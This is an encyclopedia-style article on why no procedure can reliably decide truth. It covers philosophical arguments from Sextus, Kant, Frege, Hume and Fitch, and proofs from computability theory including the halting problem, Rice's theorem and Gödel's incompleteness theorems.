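# Limits of algorithmic truth detection: why no procedure can reliably decide what is true

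## What it would take for a procedure to decide truth

Algorithmic truth detection is the attempt to settle whether a statement is true by following fixed instructions, without using judgement. Its most ambitious form is a single machine that takes any statement and answers "true" or "false". Nobody has built such a machine. Evidence about whether anybody could comes from philosophical arguments, proofs in logic and in the theory of prediction, statistical results about language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the track record of automated fact-checkers.

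According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull wrote around 1300 of a general technique for gaining knowledge about all natural things, and designed small devices of stacked discs to answer questions in particular fields. In the seventeenth century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a method as mechanical as multiplication that would work for metaphysics, physics and ethics as well as mathematics. People in a dispute could then say, "Let us calculate, without further ado, in order to see who is right." In 1921 Heinrich Behmann, a member of David Hilbert's group of mathematicians at Göttingen, restricted the goal to logical and mathematical statements and made it exact. He wanted full instructions for finding out, by a deterministic calculation with finitely many steps, whether a given statement is correct.

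A procedure that decides truth must handle every statement in its range, including statements nobody had thought of when it was built. It must always finish and always give the right answer. It must also use the same instructions for every statement, so a mathematician who devises a new argument for each hard case does not qualify. The statements themselves must be clear enough to be true or false; "It is raining", for example, needs a place and a time. Dropping any one of these requirements changes the task, in some cases from impossible to trivial.

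### Deciding, semi-deciding and computing in the limit

A procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of exact instructions that a computer could follow, and it may run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slightly stricter notion, the "effective method", which must also reach its result in finitely many steps, be something a person could in principle carry out with paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity.

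The truth-table test is an effective method for determining whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true regardless of which of its parts are true. It works by checking the formula on every combination of true and false for the parts. Thirty parts have more than a billion combinations, so a method can exist in principle and still be impractical. The definitions below concern only what is possible in principle.

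To prove anything about all procedures, logicians needed an exact definition of a procedure. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing advanced independently, holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by an effective method. If the thesis is correct, proving that no Turing machine can do a job also proves that no effective method can. Such a proof also applies to software on an ordinary digital computer, including language models.

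We can distinguish the different kinds of success by asking whether a given program ever stops. *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) gives a short program for which the answer is not obvious. The program starts with a positive whole number. As long as the number is greater than 4, the program halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, it goes to 22, 11, 34 and so on, and stops at 4 after fourteen rounds. When Solomonoff wrote, people had tried every starting number up to more than sixty million and the program had always stopped, but no one was certain that it would stop for every positive whole number.

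To *decide* a kind of question is to answer yes or no correctly, in finite time, on every question of that kind. Some questions about whether a program stops are easy to decide. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives the example "Does the program stop within ten steps?", which can be answered by running the program for ten steps. If a step is one round of Solomonoff's program, the answer for a start at 7 is no. Without the time limit, this method fails, because a program that is still running after ten billion rounds may stop on the next one or never. No procedure can decide for every program whether it ever stops, a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

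A procedure *semi-decides* a kind of question if it outputs "yes" in finite time whenever that is the correct answer, but may run for ever when it is not. Running a program and reporting "yes" if it stops semi-decides whether it stops. If the program never stops, no report comes, and the person waiting can never tell whether it will stop tomorrow or run for ever.

A procedure can also reach the right answer for every program if it doesn't have to announce when its answer is final. It writes down "no", runs the program, and changes the "no" to "yes" if the program stops. With Solomonoff's program and a start at 7, the guess stays at "no" for thirteen rounds and changes permanently to "yes" at the fourteenth. With a program that never stops, the guess is always "no", which is correct from the beginning. Let *g*(*p*, *n*) be 1 if program *p* has stopped within *n* steps and 0 if it has not.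 Anyone can compute *g* for any particular *p* and *n*, and *g*(*p*, *n*) settles at the right answer as *n* grows. A question is *limit-computable* if a computer can reach the answer this way, revising its guess a finite number of times and never having to announce that it has finished.

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* set out this idea. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, described an endless sequence of guesses that, from some finite point on, are all correct and all the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary notion of deciding in two ways. He allowed the answer to change finitely many times, and he no longer required that anyone be able to tell whether the computation is over. Putnam acknowledged that even when we have the right answer, "we are never sure that we have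 the correct answer".

Putnam also singled out the cases in which one fixed number of revisions is enough for every input. Whether a program stops is one such case, because the procedure needs at most one revision, from "no" to "yes". A "yes" is therefore final, but the procedure still doesn't reliably decide the question, because a "no" may yet be revised.

### Soundness, coverage and two meanings of "complete"

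Besides yes and no, a checker could also output an explicit "I do not know", which is called abstention. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) defines a checker as *sound* if it returns "yes" or "no" only where that answer is correct, so abstaining never violates soundness. It defines the checker's *coverage* as the set of questions on which it returns a definite answer. To decide a kind of question, a procedure must be sound and its coverage must include every question of that kind.

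Soundness and coverage are each easy to achieve alone. A checker can be sound by always abstaining, but then it covers nothing. It can also cover every question by always returning "yes", though it will be wrong whenever the answer is no.

Imamura also distinguished abstaining from never finishing. A checker could run a program for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "I do not know". This checker is sound and, unlike a plain semi-deciding run, always finishes, but it abstains on programs that would stop at step 1,000,001. It also abstains on a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction, although any programmer can see that this program will never stop. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) states the general point that a sound evaluator can leave a question open even when the information it has determines the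 answer. An abstention alone is therefore poor evidence that a question is hard.

Coverage is easily confused with completeness, a term that logicians and students of prediction use in unrelated ways. In logic, a *complete theory* is a set of axioms that proves or refutes every sentence of its language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that contradictory axioms prove every sentence, so they too form a complete theory, though a worthless one. Mathematicians want a complete theory that is also consistent, one that never proves both a sentence and its negation. Leibniz planned something similar, a mechanical method for generating truths one after another. If the method left nothing out and never contradicted itself, a user could enter a statement and wait until either it or its negation appeared.

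A *complete predictor* is a prediction method whose errors shrink towards zero on every computable pattern. Solomonoff uses "complete" in this sense when discussing how to forecast the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. This differs from the completeness of a theory, which concerns the sentences it can prove.

### What an impossibility proof rules out

Suppose someone writes down ten yes-or-no questions, however difficult. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and exactly one is entirely correct. A very short program that stores that set and looks up the relevant entry decides all ten questions. Such a program certainly exists, but picking it out from the 1,023 others requires already knowing the answers, so it can't help anyone who doesn't know them. The same argument applies to any finite list of questions.

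Finite memory also makes it possible, in principle, to decide whether a program will stop. A real computer has only finitely many internal states, so a program that runs on it without outside input must eventually stop or repeat a state, and one could wait to see which. But the wait could be impractically long, because for a machine with a million two-state components, the number of states has about 300,000 digits.

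An undecidable class of questions is therefore always infinite. Any test that someone can set is finite, and a stored table of answers could get full marks on it, so no test score can refute a proof of undecidability. Nor can anyone derive a test score from such a proof. Imamura, whose theorem is about worst cases, said that it gives no estimate of how often language models go wrong in use.

A related confusion, which is harder to clear up, is between "every procedure fails on some question" and "some question defeats every procedure", which differ only in the order of "every" and "some". The first allows the question to be different for each procedure, while the second requires a single question that no procedure gets right. No question with a yes-or-no answer is like that, as the table argument shows when applied to one question instead of ten.

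Until November 2026 nobody had proved or refuted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Throughout that time, either a tiny program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" had the correct output, but mathematicians had no reason to trust one over the other.

The impossibility proofs of computability theory are of the first form. When a procedure fails on some question, its author can add the right answer as a special case, but the proof also applies to the patched procedure, which must therefore fail on another question. No number of patches produces a procedure that is right on every question. The proof does not show, however, that any particular question is beyond all procedures.

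Part of the trouble is that mathematicians use "undecidable" in two senses, which Poonen (2012) distinguishes in *Undecidable problems*. A family of questions is undecidable if no procedure answers every question in it. A single sentence is undecidable relative to a particular set of axioms if those axioms neither prove nor refute it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sentence that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom. Like the answer table, such a proof exists but gives nobody a reason to believe the sentence.

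### Mathematical statements, predictions and reported facts

Leibniz wanted one method for everything. The evidence about what procedures can do, however, differs a good deal with the kind of claim.

Proof is the agreed standard for mathematical statements, and a procedure can check whether a proof is valid. In a formal system each step either follows the rules or does not, so a computer can check the steps one at a time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, described the largest example so far. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for arguments that a computer can verify. A day later, a group of independent mathematicians announced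 that several Lean proof-checkers had confirmed every step. Finding a proof, or establishing that none exists, is a different task from checking one, and mathematicians have proved that procedures for it have limits.

Predictions from data are tested against later data rather than proved, and the test often doesn't show that a prediction was simply true or false. Solomonoff gave the example of a sequence of zeros and ones in which zero appears 70% of the time and there is no other apparent pattern. The sensible forecast is a probability of 0.7 that the next symbol is zero, and that forecast isn't wrong just because the next symbol is a one. The natural way to judge such forecasts is to measure how far their probabilities are from the true ones over a long run, and the theorems in this area concern whether that distance shrinks.

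Other claims report events, such as a minister meeting an ambassador on a certain day. Definitions and future data may never settle such a claim, and a checker has only documents, photographs and testimony to go on. The definition of an evaluator in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* allows for this gap, because the evaluator's input is the available record of a thing, not necessarily the thing itself. If a real meeting and an invented one would have left exactly the same record, a sound checker has to abstain in both cases, and a faster computer would not help because it would add no evidence.

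Checkers of reported facts are also hard to score. Measuring a checker's accuracy requires ground truth, the answers that count as correct, and for news and history those answers usually come from people who worked from the same sort of record as the checker. Most of the evidence about claims of this kind therefore comes from experiments and records of use, in the form of error rates measured against people's verdicts.

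## Philosophical arguments against a general test of truth

Scoring a truth checker requires correct answers, and getting correct answers seems to require a checker that already works. Greek philosophers argued over this circle about two thousand years ago in debates about the criterion of truth, a standard for telling true claims from false ones. Two schools believed they had one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), the Epicureans started from basic truths that came from the senses, feelings and concepts people already had, and used them to work out less obvious matters. The Stoics relied on a kind of impression so clear and distinct that it guaranteed its own truth.

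Sextus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, objected that the mind can't tell which of its impressions resemble external things, because it has access to those things only through the senses. In the same way, someone who has seen a portrait of Socrates but doesn't know Socrates can't tell whether the portrait is a good likeness.

### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, listed five ways of bringing people to suspend judgement, and three of them work against any proposed test of truth. If a defender of the test offers a proof that it works, a critic can ask for a proof of that proof, and so on without end. If the defender uses the test to show that the test works, the argument is circular. If the defender offers no support at all, the test rests on an assumption, and a rival could just as well assume the opposite.

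The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces the problem to two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? Each seems to need an answer to the other first. Floridi, in *The Problem of the Justification of a Theory of Knowledge*, traced the problem from Sextus through the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who made it a standard topic in the twentieth century. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, was tempted to say that nobody has begun to philosophise until they have faced the problem and seen how unappealing every solution is.

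Chisholm recognised three responses. Inspectors who must separate genuine banknotes from forgeries without help from the mint could respond in the same three ways. A *particularist* starts with notes that everyone takes to be genuine and looks for features they share. A *methodist* starts with a rule, such as "genuine notes have a watermark", and sorts the notes by it. A *sceptic* replies that nobody can pick out genuine notes without a rule or justify a rule without notes known to be genuine, so the inspectors can't begin.

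Chisholm preferred particularism. He thought that the methodist's starting rule would be sweeping and arbitrary, and that the empiricist version of methodism would throw out much of what people ordinarily know. He offered little positive argument for particularism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his argument came down to the remark that "we do know many things, after all", which particularists already assume. He admitted that all three responses beg the question and that the problem has no solution, but he considered particularism the least bad of the three because it at least let philosophers get on with describing knowledge.

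Coherentists start with both judgments about which banknotes are genuine and rules for testing them, and adjust each to fit the other. If the watermark rule rejects most of the notes that people have always accepted, the inspectors may give up the rule, or they may conclude that forgeries are common. This approach is closer to how people revise their methods in practice, but it still assumes that some of the starting beliefs are worth keeping, which the sceptic doesn't grant.

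Reliabilists question whether a test of truth must first be shown to be reliable. On their view, a person can know something because a reliable process produced the belief, even if nobody has shown this. Ernest Sosa, for example, distinguishes "animal knowledge", which needs only sufficiently reliable faculties, from "reflective knowledge", which also includes an understanding of why those faculties can be trusted. People begin with animal knowledge and use it to build reflective knowledge.

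This reply seems to let people establish that a source is reliable without independently checking it. Suppose a thermometer is accurate, but its owner has never compared it with anything. When it reads 20 degrees, the owner believes that the room is at 20 degrees and notes that the reading was correct. After a hundred such readings, the owner concludes that the thermometer has a perfect record. If each reading gave knowledge, the owner knows all the premises of this argument, yet it seems absurd to learn that a thermometer is accurate in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the complaint as one about knowledge that is "too easy". Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it would block the argument, but it would also bring back the problem of the criterion.

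The reliabilist seems right that a working test of truth could exist, and the sceptic seems right that no one could certify one without assuming something. A thermometer can be accurate even if its owner can't prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same distinction to Sextus, noting that if the Epicureans were right that perception is a criterion of truth, then a sceptic with working eyes has a criterion even if he doubts that there is one. Sextus would have considered it dogmatic to claim that there was no criterion. Instead, he offered arguments that seemed as plausible as his opponents' and suspended judgement. The problem of the criterion is therefore an obstacle to being certain that a test works, but it leaves open whether some procedure always gives the right answer.

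### Kant and Frege on a universal mark of truth

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that the demand for a universal test of truth is self-contradictory. He accepted the usual definition of truth as the agreement of a judgement with its object. On this definition, a judgement is false if it doesn't fit its own object, even if it would be true of something else. "It has four legs", for example, is true of a horse but false of a hen. A universal test would have to work for every judgement whatever its object, so Kant reasoned that it would have to ignore the differences between objects. But those differences determine whether "It has four legs" is true. He compared asking for such a test, and trying to answer, to one person milking a he-goat while another holds a sieve.

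Kant did accept a partial test. Any judgement that contradicts the laws of logic is false, whatever it is about. But a false judgement can still pass this test, as "The hen has four legs" does.

Kant infers that a test that works for every object must ignore the differences between objects. This step is doubtful, because a test could cover everything by treating different things differently. An enormous handbook, for example, could give instructions to count legs in one chapter and weigh samples in another. It would still be a single list of exact instructions, and Kant gave no reason why such a list couldn't cover every subject.

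His argument succeeds against a test that examines only the statement. "The hen in the yard has a broken leg" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so someone who studies only the words can't be right on both days except by luck. This applies even to an inquirer who would accept an uncertified method. The truth-table test is enough for exceptions such as "Either the hen has a broken leg or it does not", which is true because of its form. In the 1930s, logicians took up the separate question of whether a comparable test exists for all of mathematics, with results such as Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

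In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), the German logician Gottlob Frege (1918) attacked the definition that Kant had accepted. He asked what it could mean for an idea to agree with a thing, and argued that only things of the same sort can agree completely. A person can check a banknote by trying to make its image coincide with that of a genuine note, but it would be ridiculous to try this with a gold coin and a twenty-mark note. An idea of Cologne Cathedral isn't a building, so it can't agree completely with the cathedral.

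If agreement in some particular respect is enough, then to decide whether the idea is true, a person must find out whether it is true that the idea and the cathedral agree in that respect. That is another question about truth, which would have to be settled in the same way. Frege thought that every other definition of truth would fail in the same way, because a definition lists characteristics, and to apply it one must ask whether it is true that a particular case has them. He concluded that the meaning of "true" is probably unique and indefinable.

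The regress is a much weaker objection to tests than to definitions. Frege helps to explain why when he observes, soon afterwards, that "I smell the scent of violets" seems to have the same content as "It is true that I smell the scent of violets". In the same way, finding out whether it is true that the litmus paper turned red is the same task as finding out whether it turned red, and a person can do that by looking. Adding "it is true that" any number of times creates no further work. A critic could still ask why looking is reliable, but this is Sextus's question about certification again.

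### Induction and rival explanations

Looking at the paper settles what colour it is now, but in the eighteenth century David Hume asked what could justify any conclusion about things nobody has observed, such as what colour the next strip will turn. Bread has nourished people in the past, so they expect the next loaf to do so too. This inference assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Past experience can't prove it either, because using past successes to predict future ones already relies on that assumption.

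Hume's argument largely repeats the problem of the criterion, with a forecasting rule in place of a test of truth. It gives nobody a reason to expect the next loaf of bread to be poisonous. If nature is regular, people who forecast from experience will do well, though they can't prove beforehand that they will. But even for people who don't demand proof, no forecasting rule is right in every possible world, because whatever symbol a rule forecasts next in a sequence, a different one is logically possible. Results about learning from data put this in mathematical form.

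A related difficulty, underdetermination, arises when the evidence fits more than one theory. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fit the rule "double each time". They are also the largest numbers of regions a circle can be divided into by straight lines joining every pair of points on its edge, for one to five points. Doubling gives 32 as the next number, but six points on a circle give at most 31 regions. Sextus had an informal version of this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attacked causal explanations partly by observing that people often settle on one when many are available.

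The French physicist Pierre Duhem added in 1906 that an experiment tests several hypotheses together, so a failed prediction doesn't reveal which of them is false. Astronomers had already faced this problem in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and inferred an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. He proposed another unseen planet when Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, but nobody ever confirmed one. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

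Later evidence decided both cases. Before then, a checker could only have abstained or guessed, even if its makers had set a low standard of proof. This kind of underdetermination does not rule out reaching the truth eventually.

The philosopher W. V. Quine defended the stronger claim that rival theories could fit all possible observations. In Newton's mechanics, for example, every observation would be the same whether the universe as a whole were at rest or moving steadily in one direction. If one of those descriptions is true and the other false, no evidence can show which is true. Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are, and about whether the two descriptions differ in meaning.

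### Truth as what inquiry could establish

Some philosophers hold that a difference no inquiry could ever detect isn't a difference in truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists several views that are arguably of this kind. The logical positivists, or verificationists, held that a statement's meaning lies in the conditions that would verify it. Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with what people would agree on at the limit of inquiry. Hilary Putnam came to hold that truth is what people would believe in ideal circumstances for knowing. According to Michael Dummett's anti-realism, every truth can be verified.

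If a view like this is right, Sextus's comparison with the portrait is misleading, because there is no Socrates whom all possible evidence might misrepresent. On such a view, a claim that passed every test anyone could ever carry out could not be false. This is a substantial answer to the sceptic, and it removes the strongest form of underdetermination.

Peirce's view doesn't supply a procedure for deciding what is true. Every truth may have some inquiry that would establish it, even if no single method finds the right inquiry for every truth. The order of "every" and "some" matters here, as it does with undecidable questions. Peirce's view also puts agreement at the end of a process with no fixed length, so the opinion of inquirers, like a limit-computable answer, could settle on the truth without anyone being able to tell that it had settled.

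### Fitch's unknowable truths

A short proof challenges any view that every truth is knowable. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, but the idea came from Alonzo Church, who had sent it to him in 1945 as an anonymous referee. Scholars identified Church as the referee only in 2005. Hart and McGinn revived the argument in 1976 as a refutation of verificationism.

Let *p* be the statement that the number of pebbles on a certain beach at noon yesterday was even. Suppose *p* is true and nobody ever knows it. Write *Kp* for "someone at some time knows that *p*", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Then *p* ∧ ¬*Kp*, "the number was even and nobody ever knows it", is true. A six-line proof shows that nobody can know this truth.

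1. *K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*). Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone does know it.
2. *Kp* ∧ *K*¬*Kp*. Anyone who knows two things joined by "and" knows each of them.
3. *Kp* ∧ ¬*Kp*. People can know only what is true, so *K*¬*Kp* in line 2 gives ¬*Kp*.
4. ¬*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*). Line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 1 is false.
5. □¬*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*). The argument so far has used only logic and the meaning of "know", with no facts about pebbles or people, so line 4 is a necessary truth.
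6. ¬◇*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*). If something is necessarily not so, it isn't possible.

Somebody could have counted the pebbles, but then that person would have known the number was even, and "nobody ever knows it" would have been false.

Fitch's proof threatens anti-realists who hold that if a statement is true, someone could know it. If *p* ∧ ¬*Kp* is true, this principle gives ◇*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*), which contradicts line 6. So these anti-realists must deny that there are truths nobody ever knows. In classical logic, it follows that every truth is known by somebody at some time, including the number of pebbles on each beach. Timothy Williamson regards this as an embarrassment for anti-realists rather than a paradox. Others find it puzzling that such a short proof can derive the absurd claim that every truth is known from the modest claim that every truth is knowable.

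Anti-realists can reply by adopting intuitionistic logic, as Williamson pointed out in 1982. In this logic, refuting the denial of a statement doesn't establish the statement. It still follows that there are no unknown truths, but it no longer follows that every truth is known. However, this reply has consequences for ordinary facts that are hard to accept. If nobody ever knows that the number of pebbles was even, intuitionistic logic and the anti-realist principle together imply that it wasn't even. Percival showed in 1990 that the same reasoning rules out undecided statements. If nobody ever knows whether the number was even, it follows both that it wasn't even and that it's false that it wasn't even, which is a contradiction. Some anti-realists accept such consequences as part of their theory of truth.

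Dorothy Edgington keeps ordinary logic in her reply and distinguishes the situation a person is in from the situation that person knows about. Somebody in another possible situation counts the pebbles, and perhaps that person could know that in *our* situation the number was even and nobody counted. Williamson pressed the difficulty of explaining how the counter's thoughts could pick out our situation from all the others that didn't come about in theirs. If the counter says "the actual situation", the phrase refers to the counter's own situation.

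Neil Tennant instead restricts the principle "if true, then knowable" to statements that can be known without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's. Critics call this ad hoc. Tennant answers that the important disagreement is over whether any truths are unknowable for reasons other than their logical form, and that Fitch's example doesn't bear on it. Dummett restricts the principle to "basic" statements, which have no logical structure. This also blocks the proof, but Tennant objects that it excludes many complex statements that people can plainly know.

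Williamson tried to rebuild the paradox within Tennant's restriction. Let *n* be the number of books on his desk, and consider the statement "*p*, and if anyone ever knows *p* then *n* is even". Since *p* is a truth that nobody ever knows, the statement is true. If it is knowable, there is a possible situation in which someone knows it, and therefore knows *p*, so *n* is even in that situation. But *n* stands for one particular number, and a number can't be even in one situation and odd in another, so *n* is even. The same argument with "odd" proves that *n* is odd. Tennant replied that one of the two statements always breaks his restriction. If *n* is 13, knowing the "even" version would imply that 13 is even, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether, or where, Fitch's proof goes wrong.

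Fitch's proof doesn't depend on any demand for certainty, and similar paradoxes arise with rational belief in place of knowledge. If the proof is sound, it applies to every inquirer. But it concerns what people can know, which is different from what a machine can print. A program that prints "true" in response to everything gives the correct answer to "the number was even and nobody ever knows it" if that statement is true. But nobody can learn this from the printout, because a reader who came to know that the number was even would make the printed answer wrong.

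## Proofs that mathematical truth cannot be decided

Between 1931 and 1936, Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that the procedure Behmann wanted for mathematics does not exist, even for statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Statements about whole numbers should suit such a procedure better than any others, because their truth never changes and nobody needs witnesses or documents to check a statement like "17 is a prime number". The proofs rest on the diagonal argument, which takes any given procedure and constructs a case on which it fails. The argument is easiest to follow with programs.

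### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and decides whether the program halts on that input. Programs are pieces of text, so one program can be the input of another, or of itself. For instance, a word counter can count the words in its own code.

Suppose somebody offers such a procedure, called *H*. Anyone who has *H* can use it to write another program, *Q*, which works as follows.

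1. *Q* takes the text of some program *p* as its input.
2. *Q* runs *H* to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
3. If *H* answers "yes", *Q* goes into an endless loop. If *H* answers "no", *Q* halts at once.

When *Q* runs on its own text, *H* must decide in step 2 whether *Q* halts on that text. If *H* answers "yes", *Q* loops for ever, so the answer is wrong. If *H* answers "no", *Q* halts at once, so that answer is wrong too. If *H* never answers, it has failed to decide the question. Since *H* could be any procedure, no procedure decides halting.

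A table shows why logicians call this argument diagonal. It has a row for each program and a column for each program's text, used as input.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | halts | runs for ever | halts |
| Program B | halts | runs for ever | runs for ever |
| Program C | runs for ever | halts | halts |
| Program *Q* | runs for ever | halts | runs for ever |

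The entries for *Q* are the opposite of those on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. *Q* therefore differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third. In a table of all programs, *Q* would differ from every program in at least one column. But if *H* worked, *Q* would be a program with its own row in the table, so it would have to differ from itself. Georg Cantor had used the same method in 1891 to prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of zeros and ones.

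Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and his main theorem was that no procedure decides whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. He used this to prove that no procedure decides whether a machine ever prints a particular symbol, such as 0. That is nearly the halting problem, because "print 0" can be replaced with "halt". Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

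An observer can recognise a program that halts or returns to an earlier state, so the hard cases are programs that run for ever without repeating a state. Hamkins and Nenu describe one such program, which searches for pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each pair. If there are only finitely many pairs, the program will eventually print its last digit and then keep searching larger numbers without entering a loop.

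### Whether a program ever prints a falsehood

Turing's result about printing is already close to a result about truth detection. Suppose we want a checker that reads any program and decides whether it will ever print a false statement. From any program *M*, we can build a second program that runs *M* without displaying its output, then prints "0=1" if *M* halts. The second program prints "0=1" after fourteen rounds if *M* is Solomonoff's halving-and-tripling program started at 7, and never prints anything if *M* is an endless loop.

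So the second program prints a falsehood exactly when *M* halts. A checker that could decide whether any given program ever prints a falsehood would therefore decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Logicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

The only falsehood involved is an obvious one, so the difficulty lies in predicting whether it will ever appear, not in judging whether it is false. Running the second program and reading its output semi-decides whether it will ever print a falsehood. No procedure can semi-decide that it never will. If one could, running both procedures side by side until one answered would decide the halting problem.

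Some programs are still easy to check. A program that prints "1=1" over and over will never print a falsehood, and anyone who reads its code can prove it. The theorem also does not apply to a single reply from a chatbot that must stop after a fixed number of words, because a checker can wait for the reply and read it. The checker must still determine whether the statements in the reply are true.

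Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is much more general. It states that no procedure can decide which programs have a given property if the property depends only on what a program prints in response to each input, and some programs have it while others lack it. Suppose first that a program that never prints anything lacks the property, and let *A* be a program that has it. Given any program *M*, we can build a new program that runs *M* without printing anything and, if *M* halts, goes on to behave exactly like *A*. If *M* halts, the new program has the property. If *M* runs for ever, the new program prints nothing and so lacks it. Deciding the property would therefore decide halting. If a program that never prints anything has the property, the same construction works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged. The example with "0=1" is the case in which *A* prints that one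 equation.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or of how it runs, such as whether it stops within ten steps. Many of these are easy to decide.

### From programs to arithmetic

The language of arithmetic has signs for the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and equality, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for every number" and "there is a number". It can describe a computer program by encoding the list of numbers the program passes through as a single number. Gödel found ways to encode lists like this in 1931. One way uses prime factors. Solomonoff's program, started at 7, passes through 7, 22 and 11, and the number 2⁷ × 3²² × 5¹¹ encodes that list because factorising it recovers the entries. Gödel also showed how to express powers using only addition and multiplication.

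With this device, "Solomonoff's program halts when started at 7" becomes the arithmetic sentence "There is a number that encodes a list starting with 7 and ending with 4, in which each later entry follows from the one before by the halving-or-tripling rule." This sentence is true, and the list has fifteen entries. The same mechanical translation works for any program *P*, except that each entry records the program's entire memory at that step instead of a single number.

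If a procedure could decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, a person could determine whether any program *P* halts by translating "*P* halts" into arithmetic and applying the procedure. Halting is undecidable, so no such procedure exists.

Popular accounts often present this as the solution of Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. Hamkins and Nenu think it more accurate to read that problem as asking whether a sentence follows logically from given axioms. Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this either. Turing used the printing problem. If a machine ever prints 0, the record of its run up to that point is finite and can be turned into a proof that it prints 0. If it never prints 0, sound axioms don't prove that it does. A procedure for deciding whether a proof exists would therefore also decide whether the machine prints 0, which no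 procedure can do.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The modern version of Leibniz's method for generating truths is a theory with listable axioms, meaning that a program can print the axioms one by one, forever if necessary. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is such a theory. A program can also list every theorem of such a theory by working through all possible proofs in order of length.

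A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves or refutes every sentence. If a sound theory of arithmetic with listable axioms were also complete, a person could find out whether any sentence of arithmetic is true by listing the theorems until either the sentence or its negation appeared. One of them would have to appear because the theory is complete, and it would be true because the theory is sound. But no procedure can decide arithmetical truth, so every sound theory with listable axioms must leave some sentence of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and it means that Leibniz's method must either generate a falsehood or leave out a truth.

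Some programs run forever even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they do. When a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove it from the record of the run. If it could also prove that a program runs forever whenever that is true, a search through its proofs would decide whether any given program halts, which no procedure can do. The same argument applies to any stronger theory that is sound and whose axioms a program can list.

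Gödel's own proof came five years before Turing's machines. For a theory *T*, he constructed a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *T* has no proof of *G*. If *T* proved *G*, then *G* would be false, so a sound *T*, which proves only true sentences, doesn't prove *G*. *G* is therefore true, so *T* doesn't refute it either.

People often state the theorem for consistent theories rather than sound ones, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. *Incompleteness is beyond the logic of provability* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) explains that if *T* is consistent, it cannot prove *G* but could still refute it. J. Barkley Rosser solved this problem in 1936 with a more elaborate sentence that a consistent theory can neither prove nor refute.

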